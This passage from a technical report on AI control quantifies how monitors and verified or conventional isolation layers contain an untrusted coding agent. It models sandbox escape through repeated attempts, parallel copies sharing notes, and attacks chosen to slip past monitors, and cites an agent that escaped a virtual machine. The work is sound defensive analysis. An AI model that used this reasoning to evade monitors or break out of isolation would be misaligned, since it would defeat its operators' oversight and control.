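The capital letters stand for the assessor's estimates, assuming there is no shared fault. With *C* = 10⁻⁵, *P*<sub>A</sub> = 10⁻³ and *P*<sub>B</sub> = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from the shared cause. If the engineers reduce both estimates to 10⁻⁴, the product falls a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁸, but the bound only halves. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for shared causes, so it effectively sets a minimum for every such product.

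A 2005 incident on an Airbus A340 shows how a backup can fail for the same reason as the system it guards. Two engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system was meant to put the healthier one in charge. The computer it rated healthier had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft discarded its warning unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer.

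The software company would make a similar mistake if it ran its monitor on the same hypervisor as the agent. A flaw in the hypervisor could disable the monitor too, so the bound would rise from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that the layer is imperfect. Putting the monitor on a separate machine avoids this. Other shared causes of failure are harder to remove, such as an administrator's password that opens both machines, or an engineer who misunderstands which connections the agent has and configures both layers based on that misunderstanding.

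A value of 10⁻⁵ for *C* would be very hard to defend for an AI system. Nuclear engineers have decades of practice looking for shared causes, and reactors fail in fairly few ways. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that AI systems fail in more varied ways, and that the probability that their safeguards fail is harder to assess. If *C* is 1%, the monitor is the same, and the isolation layer has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1.1%. Reducing that chance of imperfection a hundredfold lowers the bound only to 1.0%.

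### How a proof bears on the probability of imperfection

A machine-checked proof establishes that code meets its specification. That isn't yet perfection, which also depends on whether the specification is right. Rushby, who had proposed the separation kernel in 1981, therefore treats a proof as evidence that lowers the probability of imperfection, and asks how the evidence could mislead. He suggests what an assessor might allow for each possibility, if the work is done carefully:

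| How the proof could mislead | Suggested chance | Example for an isolation layer |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statements don't express what people meant | 10⁻⁴ | The specification leaves out a way for partitions to communicate |
| The proof doesn't reach all of the running system | 10⁻⁴ | Unverified boot code or a compiler bug |
| The proof checker accepts a false theorem | 10⁻⁵ | A bug in the checker's core |

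The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Rushby ranks the checker last among the concerns, although people new to the subject tend to worry about it most. Every major checker has had flaws, but he knew of no false theorem that had escaped into wider use. He considers wrong formal statements the main danger and recommends challenging them. Engineers can try to prove statements that should follow from the specification, check that statements that should be false fail, and run the specification as a program. They should also test the finished system, because tests can expose a false assumption in the proof.

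The table leaves out software built to the wrong requirements, which is the most common cause of accidents in safety-critical systems. Rushby excludes it because such a mistake undermines the case for the whole system, not just for the proof. It belongs in *C* in the later formula. An access policy that connects the coding agent directly to the internet would be such a mistake.

These figures are one expert's judgment about what is achievable for small, simple safety software. An isolation layer is a harder case. seL4 has nearly 9,000 lines of C, and parts of the Nitro Isolation Engine still have no proof. Littlewood and Rushby also leave hardware failures out of their model, on the grounds that they are rarer than design faults and engineers understand them better. That reasoning works for a worn-out relay but not for a processor flaw like Meltdown, which is itself a design fault and which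 an attacker can trigger at will. For an isolation layer as a whole, the 10⁻² in Littlewood and Rushby's example is easier to defend than 10⁻⁴, but even that is a guess. They chose a cautious value because nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities.

A good track record can supply the missing evidence only slowly, because a program with a very rare fault has the same clean record as a perfect one. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests doesn't increase confidence in perfection. They settle for "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that no failure is likely in the system's lifetime. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* (2018) also uses the record of earlier systems built by the same process. Few isolation layers have such proofs, so there are few earlier systems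 to learn from.

### An adversary chooses its attempts

All of this mathematics comes from reactors and aircraft, where the situations a system faces arrive more or less at random, whereas an untrusted model chooses what to try. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is still the right way to reason about deliberate attacks, because the owner of a system is uncertain about what attackers will do and when they will succeed. Some security engineers disagree and conclude that probabilities don't apply when an attacker chooses what to do. Littlewood and Strigini add that a statement such as "design A is safer than design B" can hold for a wide range of numbers even when nobody knows the exact ones.

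The change raises the monitor's miss rate most. In the example with easy and hard attacks, each layer missed 1% of a random mix. An agent that knows which attacks are hard will use only those, so each layer's miss rate rises to 10%. The company therefore needs a miss rate measured against people or models that are doing their best to get past the monitor.

An adversary can also violate the derivation's independence assumption. At Sizewell B, a fault in the secondary system doesn't change which emergencies occur. But an agent that has found a flaw in the hypervisor will choose an attack that exploits it, and the monitor may be unusually bad at detecting that kind of attack. The bound still holds if *p*<sub>A</sub> is redefined as the monitor's miss rate on the worst attack available to the agent. That rate may be close to 1, in which case nearly all of the risk reduction has to come from the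 isolation layer.

The probability that a layer is imperfect depends much less on who chooses the attempts than its failure rate does, because searching can't reveal a flaw that isn't there. Zhao and colleagues state more generally that a system's probability of being perfect is a lower bound on its chance of running without failure for *any* length of time. An ordinary failure rate gives no such bound. For example, a layer that fails on one random attempt in 10,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 such attempts.

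This is the best argument for giving a verified layer special credit against a capable model. It holds only if the estimate of imperfection also covers hardware and timing attacks.

### Repeated attempts

The agent's gain from trying again depends on what happens when the monitor catches an attempt. Let *β* be the layer's probability of imperfection. If there is a flaw, suppose each attempt finds it with probability *s*. The monitor misses each attempt with probability *m*, independently of the others, and blocks the ones it catches.

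If the first detection leads to shutdown, the agent gets another try only when an attempt has failed and the monitor has also missed it. Adding up the chances over an unlimited number of attempts gives:

P(escape) = *β* × *ms* / (1 − *m* + *ms*)

This is never more than *β* × *m*, so the product bound holds for the whole series of attempts and not only for one. If detection merely blocks the attempt and the agent carries on, the chance of escape within *n* attempts is:

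P(escape) = *β* × (1 − (1 − *ms*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

As *n* grows, this approaches *β*, so the monitor only delays the escape. The table uses *m* = 0.10, *s* = 0.01, and an assumed flaw probability of 100% for an ordinary layer and 1% for a verified one.

| | Ordinary layer | Verified layer |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Unlimited attempts, shutdown at first detection | 0.11% | 0.001% |
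| 1,000 attempts, no shutdown | 63% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 attempts, no shutdown | Nearly 100% | 1% |

The verified layer is about 100 times better in every row, but the difference matters far more in the last two. The proof removes only about a tenth of a percentage point of risk with prompt shutdown, but almost all of the risk of escape without it.

The second row is favorable to the ordinary layer because it assumes that the agent has to search for a flaw by trial and error where the monitor can see it. An agent that has read the hypervisor's source code may already know of a flaw before its first attempt. In that case *s* is 1, and even with shutdown the risk is 10% for the ordinary layer and 0.1% for the verified one.

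Running many copies of the agent can undo the benefit of shutdown. If 1,000 copies each keep trying until the monitor catches them, and each detection stops only that copy, the chance that at least one escapes is 67% with the ordinary layer and 0.7% with the verified one. To return to the risk in the second row, the company has to stop every copy as soon as the monitor catches one.

Copies that share what they learn are even more dangerous, and OpenAI's agents have already left notes for each other. A copy that fails unnoticed can tell the others what not to try, which raises *s*. Once one copy finds a flaw, all of them can use it. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about human intruders, who may exploit a hole intensively until somebody fixes it. With *s* = 1 and *m* = 0.10, 22 further attempts give a 90% chance of escape. Blocked attempts also show the agents what the monitor catches,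 so *m* is likely to rise too. But a blocked attempt may also show the operators where the flaw is, and they can repair it if they investigate the alert quickly.

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* considers it plausible that developers will shut a model down after catching it, which it calls the "catch-then-shut-down plan". But Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* argues for also preparing for developers who knowingly keep using a model they have caught.

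False alarms are one reason not to shut everything down at every alert. If the monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000 and the company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, that rule would cause ten unnecessary shutdowns a day. An unnecessary shutdown can also be dangerous. In 1997, a monitoring system on an American Airlines flight treated readings of the aircraft's violent rolling as faulty and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover from a stall. Littlewood and Rushby therefore count unnecessary action as a second kind of failure, with its own probability and harm. For an AI agent, a short pause while somebody investigates disrupts work much less than a full shutdown and stops further attempts just as well, if it covers every copy of the agent.

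A company that lets its agents continue after a detection also increases the risk from the channels it monitors. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of bad bug fixes and the agent submits 100 of them. If the company stops the agent at the first detection, the chance that any gets through is 1%. If it only rejects the ones it catches and lets the agent continue, the chance is 63%. With *b* = 0.05, the series model then gives a total risk of 65%, and isolation that is ten times better lowers it only to 64%.

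## How well does conventional hardening hold against capable AI models?

An ordinary isolation layer almost certainly contains a serious flaw, so its value depends on how hard that flaw is to find and exploit. The difficulty varies widely between types of layer, but AI models reduced it for all of them during 2026.

### What each type of isolation leaves exposed

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts isolation methods by where they place the boundary. Confined programs can share the host's kernel, run inside a language runtime (as web pages do in a browser), or run on a separate kernel. A language runtime alone rarely suits a coding agent, which needs compilers and other ordinary programs.

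In a *container*, the host's kernel lets programs see only part of the machine but still handles their system calls directly. If the software company ran its coding agent in a container, a single serious flaw in any part of the kernel the agent could reach might give it control of the whole host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, count about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel in the two years to May 2026, though many are minor or can't be reached from a container.

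A *user-space kernel* is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the agent and the host. Google's gVisor, the best-known example, handles most system calls itself, and a filter limits it to 84 kinds of call to the host's kernel. An agent therefore has to find a flaw in gVisor or in the small part of the host that gVisor uses. But programs that rely on kernel features gVisor leaves out won't run.

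A microVM, or small virtual machine, has its own complete kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, usually in the code that simulates devices. Firecracker, which AWS wrote for its cloud services, keeps that code short by simulating very few devices, and its filter permits only 55 kinds of system call.

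Engineers can strengthen any of these by writing them in a *memory-safe language*. Firecracker is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could read or write outside its own memory. But software that deals with hardware has to use raw memory addresses somewhere, and Rust permits this in code marked "unsafe". Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found a flaw in the unsafe code of a widely used hypervisor. The flaw let a virtual machine write to the host program's memory. The model could probably have used it to crash the host, but couldn't turn it into a working escape.

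Memory safety also doesn't prevent mistakes in logic. In 2026, the Firecracker project and Cloud Hypervisor, another small hypervisor project written in Rust, disclosed three flaws that could let a program cross the isolation boundary. Two were memory errors that Rust had not prevented, and the third was a mistake in handling files.

The remaining method, *removing features*, is in one respect the most dependable, because deleted code can't contain a flaw. But it can't protect the features the agent needs. The software company can remove a simulated sound card, but its agent still needs a disk and some way to fetch libraries.

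### Five sandboxes on six measures

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products for running AI-written code. They installed each one on the same server with its default settings and ran test programs to see what the code inside could reach, what it could learn about the host, and which extra protections an operator could add. They took the other three measures from public records of vulnerabilities, patch speed and *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many malformed inputs and watching for crashes. They did not try to break out of any of the products, and they left out timing leaks and attacks by one customer on another.

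| Product and type | Risky kernel features reachable (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) | Protections the product blocks (of 7) | Boundary-crossing flaws published in two years | Time since last engine update | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona, container | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Current | Narrow |
| gVisor, user-space kernel | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Current | Continuous |
| E2B, small virtual machine (Firecracker) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 399 days | None |
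| Arrakis, small virtual machine (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 471 days | Tests written but not run |
| Microsandbox, small virtual machine (libkrun) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Current | None |

Attackers have used all 14 kernel features before to take over a machine or escape a container. Daytona and Microsandbox both expose 11, but the exposure is more serious in Daytona because it uses containers, where the host's kernel handles the requests. Microsandbox uses small virtual machines, where requests go mostly to the virtual machine's own kernel, and breaking that kernel doesn't in itself give the agent control of the host. Daytona also runs its containers in a mode that turns off several of the usual restrictions, so a container can be less exposed than Daytona's result suggests.

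Firecracker shows why a small attack surface isn't enough. It had the shortest list of permitted system calls in the comparison, yet both of its published flaws crossed the boundary, because they were in code it couldn't do without. (Nobody had demonstrated a full takeover of a host with either.)

The zero for Microsandbox is the most misleading number in the table. Its engine, libkrun, has no published vulnerabilities, probably because few people have looked for them. It has no public fuzzing, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it. They leave Microsandbox out of their vulnerability ranking and consider it the riskiest of the five for undiscovered flaws.

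The patching results are perhaps the most useful to an operator. The makers of Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released a fix on the same day they announced each flaw, but products built on those engines did not adopt the fixes. Arrakis had missed 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, two of which repaired serious flaws, and people who ran E2B on their own servers had gone at least 44 days without the fix for a flaw that let code cross the isolation boundary. Google fixes flaws in gVisor before announcing them, so its users had received four recent fixes 165 to 458 days before the announcements. Daytona, which had the weakest isolation of the five, was up to date.

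Fuzzing varied just as much within one type. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing tests, but their automatic checks only confirmed that the tests compiled. One of the tests covered a component with a serious boundary-crossing flaw, which an outside security auditor found by hand. AWS may well fuzz Firecracker privately, but public records wouldn't show it.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that no single measure is a sound basis for comparing products, and they decline to combine their six measures into one score. gVisor comes closest to doing well on all six. No product combined a separate kernel with continuous public fuzzing, so a buyer must choose between the stronger type of boundary and the better-tested one. The figures are from May 2026, and the version lags could have changed within a week. A company that runs E2B or Arrakis itself can fix its version lag far more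 easily than it could redesign a container.

Fewer than 40% of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey ran their agent in a sandbox at all. The survey was informal, and Prasakis recruited respondents through his own professional network and university, so the share among all users could be quite different.

### One virtual machine and one agent

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), an August report from the security company Trail of Bits, describes an AI agent that escaped a conventional virtual machine three times by Dinaburg's count, even after updates. The escapes all happened on one developer's machine, which ran a general-purpose hypervisor with far more features than Firecracker. Before the last escape, Dinaburg had removed the features he didn't need, which is some evidence that trimming such a hypervisor isn't enough.

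The test refutes the common assumption that an up-to-date virtual machine is safe by default. But it covered only one machine, so it doesn't give a failure rate or show how a hypervisor designed to be small would have performed. The agent worked on its own for about 12 hours at a stretch, which costs little compared with hiring an expert for the same job.

### Why bug-finding skill serves both sides

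The best-documented evidence on AI bug finding comes from Anthropic's work with Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program and its source code and asked it to find a security flaw. Many copies ran in parallel, each starting from a different file, and another copy checked the results.

The model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known mainly for its security, and would let an outsider crash the machine. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000. Outside experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

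The change from one model to the next was largest in *exploitation*, which means taking advantage of a flaw once it is found. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 took complete control of none. Anthropic was testing its own models, but later events have made the results easy to believe, and stronger models have been released since.

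Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this skill, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to general improvements in coding and reasoning. They say the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. Attackers and defenders both start by reading the code, finding an assumption that can fail, and constructing an input that makes it fail. A defender then uses that input to confirm the flaw and test a repair, while an attacker develops it into an exploit.

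A patch can help attackers as well as defenders, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reported in November that Google had discovered an AI system built to do this. AI may not need the patch to find the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch came out, when he knew only roughly what it concerned.

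So far, whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI depends on the software. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested models on five programs or protocols with unpublished flaws, so that no model could have seen the answers. The models scored higher at repair in two of the five and higher at attack in the other three. They did better at repair on tasks based on flawed cryptography.

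They also ran three AI systems on 209 published memory flaws:

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

The two OpenAI models ran in the same software, so their results are the easiest to compare. The newer model succeeded at 40 more attacks than the older one but only three more repairs. One pair of models is weak evidence of a trend, but it gives some reason to doubt that the two skills will improve together. The repairs may also be less effective than they appear, because a repair only had to stop the original attack to count as a success. In a separate experiment, Heldt and colleagues tried further attacks after a defender had stopped the first one, and another attack worked in 92 of 524 cases (about 18%).

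### One finding in curl, and then many more

curl is a program and software library that transfers data over networks. It has about 176,000 lines of C, a language without memory safety, and more than 20 billion installations. Its developers have fuzzed it for years, and before Mythos they had already used several AI tools, which led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. If conventional hardening works anywhere, it should work there.

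In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos scanned curl and sent its developers a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that his team accepted one as a vulnerability, with low severity. Of the other four, three described behavior that curl's documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, but added that AI tools in general find far more flaws than older tools did.

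The result could mean that curl had few flaws left, or that this scan missed most of them. What happened next favors the second reading:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos scan | 5 claimed, 1 confirmed |
| Early June | One-week review by a Trail of Bits engineer | 22 issues, 1 confirmed within days |
| Late June | New release | 18 fixed: 4 medium, 14 low |
| September | New release | 9 fixed |
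| October 14 | New release | 24 fixed, one of them rated high |
| October 24 | Waiting for the next release | 13 confirmed |
| November 5 | Anthropic's automatic scanner | 45 claimed: 1 medium, 44 low |

The June figures come from Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). The autumn figures come from Stenberg's *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, his *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, his *curl on OSS-Scanner* and a press release from AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI bug finding. The count of 45 in the last row and the ratings are the scanner's own. The curl team rejected four of the five "confirmed" findings in May, so it may reject some of these too.

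Curl fixed 59 vulnerabilities in four releases, including eight in April's, which is about a quarter of all it has ever published. A single scan with one finding was therefore poor evidence that the code was nearly clean. But most of the flaws were minor, and October's was only the third that the project had rated high since 2021. Years of hardening seem to have removed most of curl's dangerous flaws, but far from all of its flaws.

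Few isolation layers have been tested as much as curl. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count about 85,000 lines of code in Firecracker, roughly half of curl's total, and about 310,000 in runc, which runs Daytona's containers.

### The finite-bugs argument

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They point to fuzzing, which people once feared would help attackers but is now a standard defensive tool. The argument is that a program has a finite number of flaws, AI tools find flaws without adding any, and each repair leaves one fewer for an attacker. If defenders search first and repair quickly, attackers should eventually have no flaws left to exploit.

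The premise is true of code that nobody changes. Most programs do change, and a little arithmetic shows what that does. Suppose developers add *n* serious flaws a year, and each year they find and fix a share *f* of the flaws present at the start. The number of flaws *B* stops falling when fixes only just keep up with additions:

*f* × *B* = *n*, so *B* = *n* / *f*

If the program gains ten new flaws a year and each existing flaw has a 20% chance of being found and fixed that year, the number of flaws settles at 50. If better tools raise that chance to 90%, it settles at about 11, nearly all of them new. Searching old code more thoroughly then hardly helps, and further progress depends on preventing new flaws. If AI reviewers also catch nine in ten flaws before release, the number falls to about 1, though repairs that introduce new flaws raise it again.

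So the argument supports a large reduction but not zero, and it works best for small programs that rarely change. *Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) proposes a way to test whether real projects are on this path. If tools are clearing out the old flaws, the flaws they report should be getting younger. In April 2026, Stenberg saw no decline in the age of the flaws reported in curl, and no drop in the number of bug fixes. The June release then fixed a flaw from 2001. This is only one project over a short period, but the long-run claim has little direct support so far. curl also merges about ten changes a day, so *n* isn't close to zero.

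The most impressive numbers in the case come from *early access*. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could search their code before attackers had a similar model. Participants found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a November editorial in Times Leader. That is a real head start, but the flaws also have to be fixed. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found by then.

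The head start also lasts only until others have comparable models. Heldt and colleagues tested models on unpublished flaws, and the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 0.59 and 0.52 at attack on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.60 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each score is based on only nine or ten comparisons, but the results don't suggest that one company can hold attackers back for long by restricting access to its models.

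*Fast patching* has the weakest support. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argues that once flaws are easy to find, the bottleneck moves to checking reports, writing repairs and getting them to users. For example, curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so they could recover from the load, and in October they were receiving about ten a day. They then began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public because the private process took too much of their time.

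After a patch is released, users still have to install it. The Times Leader editorial cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and says that companies still normally take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws.

Attackers are exploiting more vulnerabilities than last year, but still only a small share of those published, according to Google figures in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google saw attackers use 0.23% of the vulnerabilities published in 2026. That percentage is low partly because the number published each month doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, though the editorial takes such numbers as a sign that defenders are ahead for now. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months and 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two thirds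 in the monthly rate. Google's researchers think most of this increase comes from flaws that were already public, so faster patching would have prevented much of it. In one case, attackers were using a flaw within four days of its publication, after an AI agent working for defenders had discovered it.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why speeding up one part of defense may not help. It tracks how long flaws last and how attacks on them grow. In one version, total exploitation stays limited only if attacks spread more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them. In a hypothetical numerical example, AI speeds up everything, but discovery doesn't keep pace with attacks, even though patching does, and the number of exploits grows without limit. The condition implies that the slower of the two defensive steps is the one to improve.

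The software company can patch more easily than most users because it needs to update only the servers that run its agents. It can do that within hours if somebody is responsible for it. But it can't patch a flaw that no defender has found, and an agent that is good at finding flaws may discover one from inside the virtual machine. The company therefore depends on its hypervisor's developers having searched for flaws at least as well as its own agent can.

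Conventional hardening gives defenders no reliable way to check that they have found every vulnerability. A search that finds none doesn't show that none exist, as Anderson warned about hired attackers. According to AISLE, other AI systems had stopped finding vulnerabilities in curl by August. AISLE then submitted 29 findings, and the curl team accepted 28. The company has a product to sell, but curl's October release included 18 of its discoveries.

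Comparing two separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one tool finds 20 flaws and another finds 10, including 5 that the first also found. The first tool found half of the second tool's flaws, so it may have found half of all the flaws, which would make the total about 40. Together the tools have found 25, leaving about 15. However, this assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Some flaws are hard for every tool to find, so the estimate will usually be too low, and it will leave out the flaws that a more capable model would be the first to find.

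## What does verified isolation cost, and are AI proof tools changing the price?

A proof removes the need to estimate how many flaws remain in the code and properties it covers. But verified isolation requires making the proof, keeping it valid as the code changes, giving up speed or features, and moving existing systems onto the verified base. AI has sharply reduced the cost of making and maintaining proofs since late 2025, but has done less to reduce the other two burdens.

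### Making the proof

For years, seL4 was the standard example of how much work a proof takes. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of C. This work proved only functional correctness, and the integrity and confidentiality theorems came later. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. He argues that for most software, the bugs cost less than the proof that would remove them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs.

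For the Nitro Isolation Engine, Becker, Chong and colleagues count about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, up from the 260,000 that Mulligan reported in December 2025. The announcements don't give the length of the engine's own code, so its proof-to-code ratio can't be compared with seL4's. The ratio might mislead anyway. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article about the proof assistant AWS used, much of the total describes the processor, the engine's operations and the security properties.

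The most informative recent case is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they verified it using proofs written by AI agents.

| | seL4 (2009) | Nitro Isolation Engine (2026) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines | Not given | 6,657 lines |
| Models and proofs | 200,000 lines | 330,000 lines | 1.27 million lines, plus 0.33 million that tools generated |
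| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | – | 190, without the generated part |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years | Not given | Two researchers, 102 days |

Per line of code, the xv6 proof is eight times as long as seL4's, yet it took far less human work. Proof length is a poor measure of human work when AI agents write the proof. Some of the extra length comes from reasoning about the compiled machine code, running on the official model of a RISC-V processor, so that nobody has to trust the compiler or the boot code. The agents also spelled out steps that a human would leave to automatic search, because the resulting proof is faster to check.

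The xv6 project took just over half a person-year, assuming both researchers worked on nothing else. Per line of kernel code, that is about 1/27 of the effort seL4 needed. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a similar reduction, by a factor of 20 to 40, for security programs that AI agents wrote and proved in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with its own proof tools. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000 and the project also rented some machines, so most of the remaining cost is the experts' time.

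The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. Kaashoek and Zeldovich maintain xv6, have years of experience verifying file systems, and could build on a processor model and a library of proof methods that the seL4 team didn't have. Their theorem also leaves out noninterference, so it establishes that a process can't corrupt the kernel but not that one process can't learn another's secrets. Protecting those secrets is half of what an isolation layer is for. But the theorem does cover multiple processor cores and devices that write directly to memory, which seL4's proofs don't.

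### What the agents can and can't do

Two other 2026 projects had AI models write new proofs for seL4 theorems that people had already stated and proved. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), the model proved 341 of 660 theorems, or 52%, with up to 256 attempts at each. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a small model trained on other seL4 proofs with conventional proof-search tools. Their system proved 77.6% of about 2,800 theorems, compared with 7.8% for an earlier AI system.

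The 77.6% includes many short proofs. The system proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines, and the theorems it proved account for 36.2% of all the lines. He and colleagues also simulated an expert who starts each proof and lets the system finish it, and they estimated that this would save 79.8% of the effort. But that estimate gives a one-line proof the same weight as a hundred-line proof, and nearly all of it comes from the 77.6% of theorems that needed no expert. The 36.2% is probably a better guide to the labor saved.

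These tests also leave out a hard part of the job, because people had already divided the correctness of seL4 into thousands of separate statements. For xv6, the agents had to help write the statements as well as prove them, and this is where they needed the researchers most. The agents could usually prove a function correct once it had a clear specification, but they were bad at inventing abstractions. In the file system, for example, they reasoned about raw disk blocks, and the specifications grew unmanageable until the researchers made them introduce the ideas of a file and a directory. Several times an agent spent days producing more lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to discard its work and start again with a more precise request. The researchers typed 6,058 prompts in all, about 59 a day, and half had 13 words or fewer.

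*SafeJIT* (2026) describes how one researcher and a set of agents used the xv6 approach to verify another program, a small just-in-time compiler, in four weeks. A just-in-time compiler turns a program into machine code while that program is running.

Discussions of using AI to secure software sometimes cite a much larger figure, about $1 billion in AI tokens. That is the median of a rough estimate of the cost of finding and patching flaws across security-relevant open-source software, excluding pay for supervisors and reviewers. It doesn't cover proving isolation, so it isn't comparable to the $3,000 for xv6.

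### Keeping the proof valid

Maintenance is one of the biggest burdens of formal proof, according to the software company Tweag (2026), because even a small change to a program can break its proofs. The xv6 proof is an extreme case. It concerns the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so an edit that shifts code in memory affects every proof that refers to an address. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would be willing to repair those proofs after every change.

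They updated the proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times. The median update changed 2,822 lines of specification and proof. For the 25 updates with surviving records, it took:

- 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts at the median
- 12.2 hours in the worst case
- 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of all the agent time in the project

In the worst case, the C code had gained a new check, so the specification had to change as well as the addresses. Changing the specification seems to be the main reason an update takes a lot of work. Changing the assumptions about hardware can also take a lot of work. When the researchers replaced a simple model of shared memory with a more realistic one, an agent spent about two days on a single component without making progress. Two other agents then reviewed its plan about ten times in a few hours, and the first agent finished the proof in two more hours.

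Companies normally take 30 to 60 days to fix a critical flaw, so even 12 hours spent re-verifying a small kernel need not delay an urgent patch. But the people who made these updates had just built the proof and knew it thoroughly. A team that inherited it years later might need much longer.

### Lost features and the cost of moving

Designers have often kept proofs manageable by simplifying the system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe a group of kernels whose proofs are largely automatic, but only because their designs are restricted, for example by not allowing interrupts during a system call. Those kernels also don't support concurrency. xv6, which was not designed for verification, gave up much less. It lost a debugging command that listed the running processes, and its routine for printing error messages now has to wait its turn like everything else. When proof labor is cheap, verified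 systems can therefore need less simplification than they used to.

Making proofs easier to produce can't remove restrictions that come from the security property itself. Confidentiality in seL4 still requires a fixed schedule, and time protection still uses processor time to clear caches. The xv6 proof requires neither only because it doesn't cover confidentiality.

Moving an existing system to verified isolation is a separate expense. AWS designed its engine for verification from the start and kept its older hypervisor above it. A company that adopts seL4 gets the kernel and its proofs for free, but still has to supply device drivers, set up the virtual machines and adapt its tools. If the company edits the verified code, the proof doesn't cover the new version until someone repairs it.

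Another option is to leave a system in place and verify its most exposed parts. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes one such project. Linux now has more than 90,000 lines of Rust, including a new version of Binder, which carries messages between apps and system services on Android phones. The team asked Binder's maintainers which properties mattered, then used AI provers to show that the code that unpacks messages never crashes the kernel, whatever an app sends. The proof covers only that part of Binder, and it depends on an unproved assumption about data sizes and on a rewritten version of one data type, whose layout the team checked against the original.

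This is much less than an isolation proof, because code that never crashes can still give an app the wrong data. But the software company could use the same approach on the program that serves the coding agent's shared folder, without replacing anything else.

### Renting a verified hypervisor

A proof costs the same however many machines run the code. seL4's original proof took 20 person-years, which would cost $5 million at an assumed $250,000 per person-year. That would be $100,000 per server for a company with 50 servers and $5 per server for a cloud provider with a million.

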